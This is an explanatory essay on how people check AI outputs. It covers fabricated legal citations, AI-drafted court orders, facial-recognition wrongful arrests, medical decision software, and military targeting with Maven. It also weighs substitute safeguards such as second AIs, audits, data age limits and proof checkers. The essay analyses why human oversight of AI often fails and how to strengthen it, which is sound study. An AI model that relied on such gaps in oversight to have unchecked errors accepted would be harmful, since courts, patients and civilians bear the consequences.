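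A lawyer's duty to verify citations doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the same appeals court found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements in two lawyers' briefs. When the court asked whether they had used AI, they refused to say. It still fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. It adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or "any other source", that a lawyer hasn't personally read and verified.

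### Why courts accept almost no excuse

Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, but looking up a cited case is reasonable in almost any circumstances. Howe spent six hours on his draft, enough time to check 36 citations at ten minutes each. A lawyer who has no time to check a citation can leave it out.

When a lawyer skips the check, the work also falls to other people. In *Whiting*, the judges had to verify every citation themselves, and the city had paid its own lawyers to answer the briefs. They were probably slower than someone who had chosen the cases and knew why they mattered.

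Courts sometimes show mercy in the penalty. In November 2026 a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over citations that AI had invented, but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Receiving it late reduced his punishment but didn't excuse the breach. A New York judge was harsher, ending a case because of one lawyer's false AI citations and later ordering him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

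It isn't clear that these penalties deter anyone. By 18 February 2026, a database kept by the lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 239 American cases of lawyers submitting such errors, and the *Whiting* judges justified their larger fines by pointing out that new cases kept appearing. The count partly reflects how many lawyers now use AI, and it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Elrod's court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI text, but dropped the idea because the existing rules already required accurate filings. That seems right, since a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases it cites would probably sign the certificate too.

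Courts usually rely on the opposing lawyers to find mistakes. In *Whiting*, the city first pointed out the problem in a footnote to its brief. This safeguard is weaker if both sides draft in the same way. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that in June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after discovering that both had used AI.

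### Judges who signed without checking

Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to withdraw orders that contained serious errors. In 2025 both admitted that members of their staff had used AI to help prepare the orders. Both said the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

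Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that weren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court then published by mistake. The corrected version that replaced it still cited a case that didn't exist. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that an appeals court threw out his later injunction in October 2026 and gave the case to another judge, but did not sanction him.

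The remaining fake case suggests that nobody looked up every citation, even after the state's lawyers complained about the order. Correcting only the errors that readers report is much weaker than checking the whole text. Wingate's chambers now print out a verification of each cited case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI.

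A litigant has less protection against a judge's unchecked text than against an opponent's. An order takes effect as soon as the judge issues it, and the losing side may have to appeal to undo it. It is hard to defend fining a lawyer $15,000 for errors that only got a judge removed from the case.

### Why a face match is only a lead

Police use facial recognition to compare a face, such as a thief's on a shop's camera, with a database of driving-licence photographs or mugshots. The software measures how similar the faces are and returns the closest ones. If the thief isn't in the database, it can still return the stranger who looks most like him.

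A detective who compares the two pictures in a face recognition match will see a resemblance even if the match is wrong, just as mistaken flags in targeting usually look plausible. A careful examiner can reject a poor match, but can't tell from a close one whether it shows the thief or someone who looks like him, no matter how long they study it.

To arrest someone, American police need *probable cause*, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that the person has committed a crime. A match from a blurred image shows only that somebody in a very large database looks like the suspect. The police have to find out whether anything else connects that person to the crime, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or the stolen goods.

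Police departments have long told their officers this. But the ACLU of Maryland, a civil-liberties group, writes that the police had received such a warning before most of the known wrongful arrests. The warning "This is only a lead" rules out some actions without explaining what to do next. Many detectives then show the photograph to a witness.

### How a line-up repeats the match

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at several photographs and says whether one of them shows the offender. This check is less independent than it seems. The witness saw the crime and is using their own memory, but the software has already searched perhaps millions of faces for the one most like the offender's, and the detective has placed that face among five or so others that look much less like him.

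Suppose police have 600 leads from facial recognition, 150 of them wrong, and witnesses pick out the real offender 60% of the time (all the numbers are invented). Witnesses might pick an innocent person only 6% of the time if police suspected that person for a reason unrelated to appearance, but 40% of the time if the person is a lookalike.

| | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked | Share of picks that are wrong |
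|---|---|---|---|
| If the innocent suspects don't especially resemble the offender | 270 of 450 | 9 of 150 | 3% |
| If the software chose them for their resemblance | 270 of 450 | 60 of 150 | 18% |

Before the line-up, 25% of the leads were wrong. The line-up therefore removes most of the risk of a wrong lead in the first row but little of it in the second, although the detective would write "witness identified suspect" in the file in both cases.

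The case of Robert Williams was worse. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and facial recognition linked the camera footage to an old licence photograph of Williams. Police put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the theft on the footage, so she was comparing Williams's photograph with the same pictures the software had used. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

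A judge had approved the warrant, but judges rely on what detectives tell them. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts the allegation that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the application.

### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The terms on police practice matter more here. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main ones:

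- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a line-up based only on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

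The court can enforce the agreement for four years. Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. On the same page, the ACLU calls a line-up based only on a facial recognition match "rigged" and says such line-ups led to every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit.

The second term is the most useful because it sets the order of the checks. If the detective must first find, for example, that the person's phone was near the shop, he will usually rule out an innocent lookalike from across the state before any witness sees the lookalike's face. The police will also lose some guilty suspects under this term, since some crimes leave no evidence except a picture and a witness. That seems acceptable for shoplifting but less clearly so for murder, though police can keep investigating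 a lead without arresting anyone.

The audit might find more errors than the lawsuits have. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, told Insurance Journal (2024) that people charged after a match and a line-up often face great pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who pleads guilty will appear in police statistics as a successful match.

### When wrongly arrested people have sued

A federal judge in Kentucky gave the clearest ruling so far in November 2026. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, allegedly on the basis of a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque.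 The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from being sued unless they broke a clearly established rule.

The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide what happened. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and the detective may still show that he had other evidence. The complaint also alleges that his department's policy treated matches only as leads, which would make it hard for him to claim that nobody had told him.

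Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Facial recognition software had matched her to footage, and the victim had then picked her from a line-up that used a mugshot taken eight years earlier. She sued a Detroit detective, but in 2025 a federal judge ruled against her, largely because American courts normally accept a victim's identification as probable cause unless the police have a reason to doubt it.

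The two results are compatible in law, since Osorio alleges that there was only a match, while the detective in Woodruff's case also had an identification. But together they encourage detectives to add a line-up after a match, because it may protect them from the damages they risk by arresting on a match alone, even though it adds little information. Detroit's settlement removes this incentive, but it applies only in Detroit.

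The detective's decision is partly understandable. The victim of a frightening crime had pointed to a photograph, few officers would feel entitled to disregard that, and detectives didn't design the procedure. But they could have used a newer photograph. When officers reached Woodruff's door, they could also see that she was heavily pregnant, which nobody had said of the carjacker, and they could have asked the victim about it with one phone call.

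Other claims are pending. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that a Tennessee woman is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four children, and she then spent six months in jail. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that a Reno case over a private security system's false match depends on how the police department trained its officers. Under federal civil-rights law, a city isn't automatically liable for an officer's mistake, but it can be liable if its failure to train officers caused the arrest.

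### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law regulates some medical software less if a doctor can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that diagnoses or recommends treatment as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a device. It must work with medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines. It must support recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

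A program that suggests a lower antibiotic dose because a patient's kidneys are failing can meet these conditions, since it can show the blood test and the guideline, and a doctor can compare them in a minute. A program that finds tumours on scans can't qualify, however good its explanations are, because it analyses an image.

To make such a review possible, the FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain to doctors in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in tests. They should also point out missing information about the patient. Software for emergencies is less likely to qualify because the doctor may not have time for the review.

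In January 2026 the FDA loosened this guidance. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list of options doesn't reliably protect against following a wrong recommendation. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed the wrong top answer most often when it headed a list of five.

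The greater weakness is that software qualifies for the exemption if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations, even if no doctor does. Congress in effect relied on doctors to catch the software's wrong recommendations and exempted it from the regulator's review, but nobody has to measure how many they catch.

### Checking a scan means reading it

When an image-reading program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether it is a false alarm. If the program marks nothing, the radiologist would have to search the whole image to find out whether it missed a tumour, which is as much work as reading the mammogram without the program.

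The FDA approved older mammogram programs as "second readers", which meant that the radiologist read the image unaided before looking at the program's marks. A program used this way saves no time, but it can draw attention to something the radiologist overlooked.

A hospital that buys a program to save time will want radiologists to read scans more quickly when the program finds nothing. The radiologists may then skip the only check that could catch anything the program missed. If a radiologist signs a report saying that a scan is clear, patients will assume that the radiologist looked at all of it.

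### Following the software, or overriding it

Under American law, a doctor is negligent if they give worse care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would, and the patient is harmed as a result. Whether the doctor followed or overrode software does not by itself determine whether they were negligent. Courts have published few rulings on medical AI so far, so lawyers mostly reason from older principles.

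In a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA, the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen examined when doctors could be liable for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 50 milligrams and a program recommends 200 for an unusual patient. A doctor who gives 200 may be liable for departing from normal care if the patient dies. If the doctor gives 50 and the patient dies because 200 was right, the doctor probably isn't liable, because 50 was the accepted dose. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes it in the unusual cases where it might help most.

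Jurors may judge a doctor partly by whether the doctor followed an AI program's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected a program's advice and harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. But when the program advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. A doctor who overrides a program's warning can also expect the patient's lawyer to find it in the records, and mock jurors have held such warnings against radiologists.

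An overseer should write down the reason for an override, which takes a minute. A note such as "The marked area is an old scar, unchanged since 2023" shows that the doctor looked and gives the next doctor something to check. Notes on overrides are less helpful if the doctor never records why they agreed with the AI.

The standard of care can also change when a check is easy. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington state's highest court held eye doctors liable for failing to test a woman who lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 had the disease, but the court reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and inexpensive. Few other courts have followed the decision, since courts normally let doctors set their own standards. Still, a doctor who skips a one-minute check of an AI recommendation may not be protected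 by the fact that colleagues skip it too.

### The cost of a check as a measure of the duty

In 1947 Learned Hand, the American judge who had also written the decision about the tugs without radios, expressed negligence as a comparison. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. For a check on an AI output, let $B$ be the burden of the check, $w$ the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check would reveal it, and $L$ the harm from an uncaught error. Skipping the check is negligent if

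$$B < w \times d \times L$$

Suppose 2% of an AI tool's citations are false, looking up a citation catches 95% of the false ones, and each false citation that gets through wastes 20 hours of the court's and the other side's time. Each check then saves them about 23 minutes on average. If a check takes the lawyer ten minutes, the lawyer must do it.

Now suppose 25% of face matches are wrong, that a morning spent on a suspect's whereabouts would expose 80% of the wrong ones, and that a wrongly arrested person spends ten days in jail. Each morning of work then prevents two days in jail on average, without counting lost jobs or frightened children. The detective's check costs far more than the lawyer's, but the argument for making it is at least as strong. (All these numbers are invented.)

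The formula explains why courts are strict about citations, but courts don't use it to apply Rule 11 or judge probable cause. It also doesn't cover what a person should do when no check is available, which is another way the professions differ.

| | Cheapest adequate check | If no check is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Look up the case and read the relevant part | Leave the citation out |
| Detective | Find evidence that doesn't depend on the face | Keep investigating and don't arrest |
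| Doctor | Compare the advice with the record, or read the image | Choose between treating and not treating, either of which may harm the patient |

Lawyers and detectives can nearly always decline to act on an AI output without wronging anyone, so the law can forbid them to act on one they haven't checked. A doctor may not have that option. If a program warns of a bleed in the brain and the only specialist is two hours away, waiting is also risky. A strict duty to check is justified when checking is easy or when refusing is safe. Most military approvers are closer to the detective than to the doctor, because they can usually hold fire.

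### A summary of 2,000 pages

The hardest outputs to verify are those that an overseer can check quickly in part but can't check in full. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and a medical record of 2,000 pages. An AI tool produces a summary with 40 statements, each linked to the page it came from. The summary doesn't mention blood thinners, and the doctor is considering a clot-dissolving drug that could cause fatal bleeding if the patient takes them.

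Brain tissue is dying while the doctor checks. Checking all 40 links would take 20 minutes, at 30 seconds each, and reading the whole record would take about 11 hours, at 20 seconds a page.

A rule that doctors must make every quick check would be wrong here. Checking all 40 links would take twenty minutes, which is too long, and could only confirm that the tool accurately copied what it included. The tool could still have missed something, and after several correct links, the doctor may start to assume that it didn't.

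The doctor would do better to start with the fact that could change the decision, which is whether the patient takes blood thinners, and leave the links about a 2009 knee operation for later. The doctor can ask the patient or a relative, look at the pharmacy's list and order a clotting test, which detects some of these drugs. The first two checks take a minute or two, and none of the three depends on the summary.

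The doctor still relies on the tool for everything else the record might contain. Without it, though, the doctor would have skimmed perhaps 30 pages and missed most of the rest. Using the summary is reasonable if it misses fewer important facts than a hurried doctor would. Nobody can learn that from one patient, and until someone has measured it, the doctor should take "no blood thinners mentioned" to mean only that the tool didn't find any.

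A legal brief can have the same gap. A lawyer may verify all 30 citations and still not know that the AI left out a recent decision going the other way. The lawyer can spend an hour searching for the other side's best authority without using the AI's draft, though no search can prove that no such case exists. Courts punish false citations much more readily than incomplete research, which is fair because a lawyer can remove every false citation but can never be sure of having found every relevant case.

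## Checking the system instead of each output

An organisation could put its effort into checking the system that produces recommendations instead of checking each one. The argument for this assumes that people rarely catch a wrong recommendation by looking at it, but that an organisation can measure how often a system errs by running it on cases with known answers. It also assumes that the people who choose, test and monitor a system can lower its error rate or stop using it, whereas an approver can only accept or reject what it produces. On this argument, the duty to verify should fall mainly on the people who choose, test and monitor the system.

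The experiments on reviewers support the first premise, although cadets with a simple visual task did much better than programmers hunting for hidden defects. Accounts of the Iran war also support the premise. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) think the targeting systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

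Improving a system can prevent more errors than training its reviewers. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch 14% of them, so 860 get through. Doubling the detection rate through training would reduce that number to 720, while halving the system's errors through better data would reduce it to 430. The advantage shrinks if reviewers are already good, since raising a detection rate from 80% to 90% also halves the errors that get through.

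### Who would carry the duty

Wolf treats the approver as one part of a method of targeting. If an extremely high share of the system's flags are wrong and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, even if every approver does their best. Wolf still considers human oversight essential, but thinks the legal debate has concentrated on operators and neglected precautions elsewhere.

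Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that an army that uses AI in targeting must also verify the AI's accuracy and reliability. Having a person make the decision isn't enough if the information comes from an opaque or poorly validated system. Gbele finds two clauses in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I that could support this duty, one on verifying targets and one on choosing the means and methods of an attack. The first seems the safer basis, because lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare.

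Gbele places the duty on commanders, but few of them could test a neural network, so the state would have to commission the tests.

Crootof puts the responsibility on the Pentagon as an institution and argues that the Pentagon has its own reasons to accept it. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Crootof doesn't expect suppliers to do the army's checking, partly because American military contractors are protected from product-liability claims and so don't pay for the harm their defects cause.

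Sometimes the fault is in the design of the controls. In 2017 a confusing navigation interface contributed to an accident on the destroyer USS John S. McCain in which ten sailors died. Clearer controls would have been a better remedy than telling the crew to pay more attention.

### Oversight rules as cover for bad tools

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

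An agency facing doubts about a tool's accuracy can still buy it by promising that a caseworker will review every output. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency can blame the caseworker.

A person who approves in name only can also keep a system outside stricter rules. In November 2026 states were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would leave out Maven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept. That definition does not distinguish an approver who investigates each target from one who accepts everything.

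Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Policymakers have largely kept to the older approach of human review, which *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds throughout the White House's recent AI framework and new state legislation.

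Green's criticism doesn't justify abolishing human review everywhere. In a randomised trial, child-protection workers with access to an algorithm's predictions reduced injuries, and a rule requiring evidence would let them continue. The rule would also stop an agency from assuming that its own reviewers are equally useful.

### The police force that hadn't tested for bias

An English court has held a public body to part of this duty. South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued because the cameras had probably scanned him twice, on a shopping street in 2017 and outside an arms fair in 2018.

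In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on several grounds. One was that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The force had never tried to check, either itself or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

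The lower court had seen no evidence that the software was biased. The appeal judges thought it was wrong to rely on this, since the duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence. An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but this didn't help the force's case, because people also make mistakes when identifying faces and the duty concerned what the force had to find out before using the software. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges found that understandable, but held that the force couldn't delegate its duty to the manufacturer.

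The force had figures on the people its software had matched, but it had deleted the data on everyone else the cameras scanned, so it couldn't calculate a false positive rate for any group. If 90% of the false matches are men, the software may be worse at recognising men, or 90% of the crowd may have been men.

The ruling is limited as a precedent because it concerns equality and sets no maximum error rate. But it means that having a reviewer at the end of the process doesn't excuse a public body from asking whether the software works equally well for everyone.

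In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police's face-matching software at different match thresholds. At higher thresholds it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but at lower ones black people had more false matches. A police force that relies on such a test therefore also has to stop officers from lowering the threshold.

### When test results don't carry over

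A system's accuracy can drop sharply when conditions change, so a test result may not apply outside the conditions of the test. In 2024, Bloomberg reported Pentagon data, repeated by Air Force Times, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These numbers describe older software, so they can't establish how accurate Maven was over Iran in 2026. They also don't separate missed targets from false positives. A system that misses 40 of 100 tanks and one that wrongly identifies 40 of 100 objects as tanks could both be described as 60% accurate. The first loses the army some targets, while the second could get people killed by mistaking their tractors for tanks.

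Accuracy also changed with the landscape. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick green jungle. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, but its confidence rating was 90%. A general attributed the errors to unsuitable training data.

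An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Crootof describes a test in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one imitated a fir tree, and the system failed to detect them.

An army has to repeat its tests when the terrain, the season or the enemy's behaviour changes, and keep checking results after it starts using the system. This is a serious limit on testing, but a poor reason to rely on approvers instead. An approver would need those tests to know, for example, that the software does badly in fog, and an army that knows this can simply forbid its use in fog.

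What the testers count also matters. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If testers score a system by targets found per hour, they could rate it as improved even though it flags more civilians.

An approver can use a system's error rate to decide how much to doubt a recommendation at first, but evidence about the particular target can outweigh it. If a target database is 99% accurate and the approver sees a playground on the screen, the playground matters far more than the database's overall accuracy.

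The approver may also be the last person able to stop a mistake. Someone who tested the system in January can't see children entering a building in February. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, says a commander will ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine.

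These objections defeat the idea that testing could replace the approver's duty altogether, though measuring the system's reliability remains a job for the army.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm in Somalia?

A track record in actual use would avoid the problem of artificial tests. The monitoring group Airwars has tried to compile one for Maven's early years. Its study *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017.

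According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its Somalia database from official statements, news reports, social media, photographs and military documents that journalists have obtained. Bot Mutiny gives the figures from the new analysis, which compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
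| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven to one in five, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

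American policy also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI.

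The count is also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that monitors may attribute another country's strikes to the United States. Airwars' summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. The minimum figures in the new analysis total 104 for four years alone, so it probably counts some allegations that the summary leaves out.

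The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused more deaths, and it doesn't claim to. But Airwars also found no evidence that Maven made targeting safer, which counts against confident statements that it did. Better evidence would require the Pentagon to disclose which strikes used AI, which it has rarely done. In early 2024 an official named some strikes in Iraq and Syria where Maven had helped find targets, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, according to Airwars.

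An accuracy test can also miss a fatal error. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the error was about who was in the vehicle, and a test of vehicle detection would still have counted Maven's result as correct.

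### Substitutes for a human check

An organisation that no longer trusts its approvers to catch errors can add other safeguards or remove the approval step.

| Substitute | Errors it can catch | Errors it shares with the first system |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI | Conflicts between a label and newer images, maps or websites | Wrong entries in data that both use, and mistakes both learned in training |
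| An audit of a random sample | Errors that occur often or have a common cause | Anything wrong in records that the auditors also use |
| An age limit on data | Changes since the last proper check | Entries that were wrong from the start |
| Two approvers | One person's slip | Anything missing from a screen that both rely on |
| No approval | None | All of them |

Central Command added a second AI check on targets after the Minab school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building was civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

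Software that looks for reasons to doubt a label can be useful even if people trusted the label too much. It may seem an odd response here because investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the second AI flags 16 of them along with 49 correct ones. Analysts who spend 15 minutes on each flagged target need about 16 hours, compared with 250 hours to check every target. They will probably find most of the 16 errors. The other four now appear to have passed an extra check, and nobody has a particular reason to look at them.

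The public information probably adds more than the second AI does, because it could contradict the old database. Two models may make the same mistakes even if different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A flag also has to stop the strike until someone resolves it, since commanders reportedly bypassed earlier warnings about old intelligence on Iran. Maven can't correct the military's master databases by itself, so if analysts remove a school from one target list but leave the database unchanged, the same error can return on the next list.

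An audit of a random sample usually misses any particular error but can show that a list is unsafe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and auditors examine 100 at random. They have only a one in ten chance of examining any given target, such as a school listed by mistake, but an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong target. At 15 minutes per target, the audit takes about 25 hours. If the auditors find an error, the army could hold the whole list until it has found the cause.

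The auditors need sources that the system hasn't used, and they have to be able to delay the campaign. Even if they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, up to about 1% of the whole list could still be wrong.

**Age limits.** American intelligence officers were already expected to update older target data with fresh imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. An age limit in the software would enforce that expectation by blocking an expired target until someone renewed it, so the check wouldn't depend on a tired approver noticing a date.

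If 1% of buildings change use each year, about 10% of ten-year-old entries are out of date, compared with 0.5% of six-month-old ones. The age limit should count from the last time someone checked the building's use, because a new photograph doesn't update an old label. Staff might still renew entries without checking them, as they may have done when they reviewed the Minab school's entry and left it unchanged.

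A second approver is most useful when they see different information from the first. One could see the system's label and sources, while the other classifies a recent image without knowing the label. If they disagree, the strike is put on hold.

Dropping the human approver at least removes a false reassurance and frees time for testing the system. This can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. For example, a benefits office could let tested software grant claims automatically but require a person to investigate before refusing one. The office would pay some ineligible people, but no eligible person would lose their income because of an unchecked refusal.

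The case for checking the system instead of each output is much weaker for air strikes. Even an approver who catches one error in seven saves some lives, and nobody can reverse a strike. An army that removed the approver would also have to justify using an autonomous weapon. The low detection rate is a reason to add other safeguards before the approver's review and to stop describing the approver as sufficient.

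### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians have found a way to rely on outputs that nobody has read in full. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Referees spent years on the proof and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

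A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. The core that applies these rules is a small program that many people can inspect.

People still have to verify that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about negative numbers but declares *n* to be a natural number, which in Lean means zero or more. The theorem then begins "if *n* is less than zero", which is never true, so the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. The proof is valid but establishes nothing about negative numbers. To catch this, a person has to read the statement and its definitions, which may fill a page even when the proof fills hundreds.

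This division of work makes sense because the computer can check thousands of steps without fatigue, and the person answers one question that requires knowing what the theorem was for.

Benefits decisions could use part of this method. If the law grants a payment to residents who earn less than a certain amount, a checker could confirm that the software applies the limit correctly to every possible income. It couldn't confirm that the income on file belongs to the claimant and not to someone with the same name. It also couldn't decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, because nobody has reduced that phrase to formal rules.

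Targeting is further from mathematics, where a proof contains everything needed to check it. Whether a building is a barracks depends on what is happening inside it, and the evidence may be old, mistaken or planted by the enemy. A checker could confirm that a building that belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy and is used by it for military purposes meets the definition of a military objective. For the school in Minab, every step of that reasoning would have been valid, but it would have started from an incorrect database entry.
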